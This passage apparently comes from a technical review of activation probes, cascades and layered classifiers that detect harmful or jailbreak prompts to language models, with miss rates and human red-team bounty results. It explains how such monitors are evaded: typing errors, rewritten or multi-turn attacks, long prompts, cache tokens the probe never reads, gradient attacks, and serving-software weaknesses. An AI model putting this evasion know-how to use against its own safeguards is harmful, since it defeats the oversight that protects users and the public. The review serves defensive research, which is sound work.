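|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 1.1% | 8% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 1.0% | 75% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 0.3% | 3% |
| MultiMax | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 5% | 45% | 0.3% | 3% |
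| Attention over sliding windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 10% | 5% | 32% | 11% | 28% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 0.3% | 20% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

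No monitor was best at everything. The moving-average monitor caught most attacks of every kind, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations, which would make it unusable for security professionals. The sliding-window probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, handled long prompts and known jailbreaks well but missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had access to the full text, missed a fifth of the rewritten requests.

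Training on suitable data fixes some of these failures. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 88%, but training cost 22 times as much. The probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks, possibly in part because its training data included few multi-turn examples.

The miss rates also depend on where the provider sets the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the sliding-window probe's false alarms on ordinary coding fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. A provider under pressure to avoid interrupting customers may therefore run a much weaker monitor than the one in the table.

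A determined attacker could evade the monitor more often than the rewritten prompts did, because each of those was a single attempt made without feedback from the monitor. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks designed with the defense in mind, and they cite research arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

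### Unfamiliar prompts and deliberate attacks

Even when nobody is trying to defeat a probe, it can fail on data that differs from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) recommends testing for this before deployment by holding out a whole dataset from training, and separately testing against worst-case attackers.

Probes can be much less accurate on datasets left out of their training. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from 29 public datasets. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When the test examples came from a dataset left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five kinds, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%.

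They also found that ordinary typing errors can hide a malicious prompt from a probe that reads only one token. With about three small errors per message, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell by about half a percentage point. A typing error changes the hidden state sharply at the affected token, and the effect fades within about ten tokens. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point of recall when the errors were close together. When errors were scattered throughout the message, even the better of these probes lost almost four points.

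A short, fixed suffix largely restores the single-token probe's recall. The server makes a temporary copy of the KV cache, adds the suffix after the customer's message, and applies the probe at the end of the suffix, where the disturbance has mostly faded. It then discards the copy, so the suffix doesn't affect the answer. This reduced the loss of recall from 12 points to 0.6, whereas training the probe on messages with typing errors left a loss of 3.7 points.

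The suffix should also avoid the coverage gap from prefix caching, for the same reason that a last-token probe does.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether the suffix's wording matters on unfamiliar attacks. They used three open models and 13 datasets, leaving one dataset out of training at a time. Using the suffix to ask the model to classify the message raised average AUROC by up to about four percentage points. Meaningless labels, such as A and B, helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", which suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for a classification at all. But the gain over a neutral suffix was modest, and a Qwen model that already did well had little room to improve. Fomin had earlier found that moving to unfamiliar datasets lowers AUROC by 8 to 16 points, so the suffix recovers only part of what a probe typically loses.

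### What a cascade inherits from its first stage

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a larger language model in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If p is the probe's score, the verdict is

- harmless, if p ≤ τ₁
- the larger model's verdict, if τ₁ < p < τ₂
- harmful, if p ≥ τ₂

The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. These figures probably describe different settings, because if every request cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. An appendix puts the share for the best cascade at about 3%. The exact saving is unclear, but all of these figures imply a large one.

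The weakness of a cascade is that the larger model never sees the requests that the probe confidently calls harmless. Let a be the share of attacks that score at or below τ₁, b the share between the thresholds, and m the larger model's miss rate on that middle group. The cascade then misses

a + b × m

of all attacks. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks score below the lower threshold, 30 fall in the middle, and 50 score above the upper one. If the larger model misses 10% of the middle group, the cascade misses 20 + 3 = 23 attacks. A perfect second stage would reduce this only to 20.

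Lost coverage in the first stage can therefore do more damage than a weaker second stage. If unread cached tokens moved ten attacks from the middle group to the bottom one, the cascade would miss 30 + 2 = 32 attacks instead of 23. The larger model reads the text and would have caught nine of those ten, but it would never receive them. Doubling the larger model's miss rate to 20% would raise the total only to 26.

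Providers can reduce this risk by setting the lower threshold cautiously. In the live trial of Anthropic's cascade, the probe sent about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one that the whole system flagged. The probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so a low score on the prompt is not final. A provider could also send every request containing tokens the probe has not read to the second stage. In a service that takes most of its input from the cache, however, this would include most requests, so storing the probe's scores is more practical.

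### Whether the model still recognizes harm

Some evidence suggests that disguising a request often reduces a model's refusals more than it reduces a probe's performance. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of seven open models. Disguises that changed a request's apparent purpose reduced refusals by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. They conclude that the model often still represents the harmful content internally but fails to act on that representation when it writes. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that safety-related activations can persist when a jailbreak succeeds.

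One detector that uses several of a model's layers correctly classified 91% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 67 to 72% for three earlier methods that use a model's internals. Its training data contrasted explicit image descriptions with descriptions of ordinary scenes at home. A probe could do well on such data partly by recognizing the topic, so these results don't establish how well it would separate a cyberattack request from a legitimate security question.

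Liu and colleagues tested attackers who knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and thresholds, and could compute gradients. These attackers always beat a probe on one layer and beat the multi-layer detector in up to 58% of cases. The attack failed consistently in a further test, but there the researchers imposed an extra constraint that a real attacker could ignore. Attacks in other dedicated studies have also defeated probes. An ordinary customer of a closed service lacks the access assumed in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the 58% figure does not estimate how often such a customer would succeed.

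Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, using a score based on the model's attention patterns instead of its hidden states. They tested 100 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B in plain and disguised form. The disguise raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for recognizing harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

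Successful attacks tended to get lower probe scores than failed ones. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, a filter based on the score blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared with three target models and two independent judges. This is likely because the model refuses the requests it most clearly represents as harmful, so the requests it answers are also hard to detect from its activations. A provider therefore can't multiply the probe's miss rate by the model's compliance rate to estimate how many attacks will get past both.

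These findings are compatible because a model can retain information that a particular score no longer picks up. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same internal features, this time to predict whether an attack would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the disguised requests and 0.875 on kinds of disguise left out of its training, but only 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. Changing what the probe learns to predict can evidently help, though much of the improvement may disappear on unfamiliar attacks.

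### More flexible probes

Another approach is to give the probe a more flexible formula than a linear probe's, which only adds up separate pieces of evidence. If one direction in the hidden state indicated a dangerous substance and another indicated a request for instructions, a linear probe couldn't make one signal count only when the other was present. Multiplying the two signals does that, because the product is zero unless both are present.

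*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a truncated polynomial classifier, which starts with a linear probe and adds products of two entries of the hidden state, then products of three, and so on up to five. The provider trains each level with the earlier ones fixed, so the classifier can stop after any level. It stops after the linear level on clear cases and continues only on uncertain ones. This cascade came close to the full classifier's performance while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe on average.

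On a dataset with many adversarial prompts, the full polynomial classifier scored only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe on F1 across four models. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. For Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe scored 97.8 on held-out training data but 88.0 on the separate test set of unfamiliar prompts, where the polynomial classifier scored 88.9. The polynomial classifier also averages hidden states over the whole prompt, so it would probably have the same trouble with long prompts and unread tokens as other averaging probes.

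### Layered classifiers against human attackers

The early paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that probes were more robust than text classifiers under attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes, a text classifier and a combination of the two on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging the two did substantially better than either alone. Probes on fewer layers did worse than the all-layer probe.

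The researchers then paid people to attack complete systems. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
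|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The oldest system failed against some attacks because neither classifier processed the whole exchange. The later systems fixed this by classifying the answer together with the prompt. The participants spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system. They found their only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours and found no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

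One success is too few to establish that the newest system is safer than its predecessors. By a standard statistical calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, a range that includes the rates of all three older systems. The bounty program was also a limited test, because experts working outside it found strategies that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

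An attack that gets past the classifiers may also make the model less useful. Two attacks of the kind that defeated the oldest system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers warn that other attacks could do less damage, so providers can't rely on this effect as a safeguard.

Google's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared directly, because Kramár and colleagues counted individual prompts that a monitor missed, in a field full of similar-looking legitimate work, while Cunningham and colleagues counted strategies that defeated a whole system on most of a set of questions. Rewording a request may well be enough to get past a probe that checks only prompts. It is much harder to get past a layered system that also checks the answer this way, so an attacker would have more reason to look for a weakness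 in the serving software. An attack using that weakness would also have to get past the checks on the answer, whose tokens the server always computes afresh.
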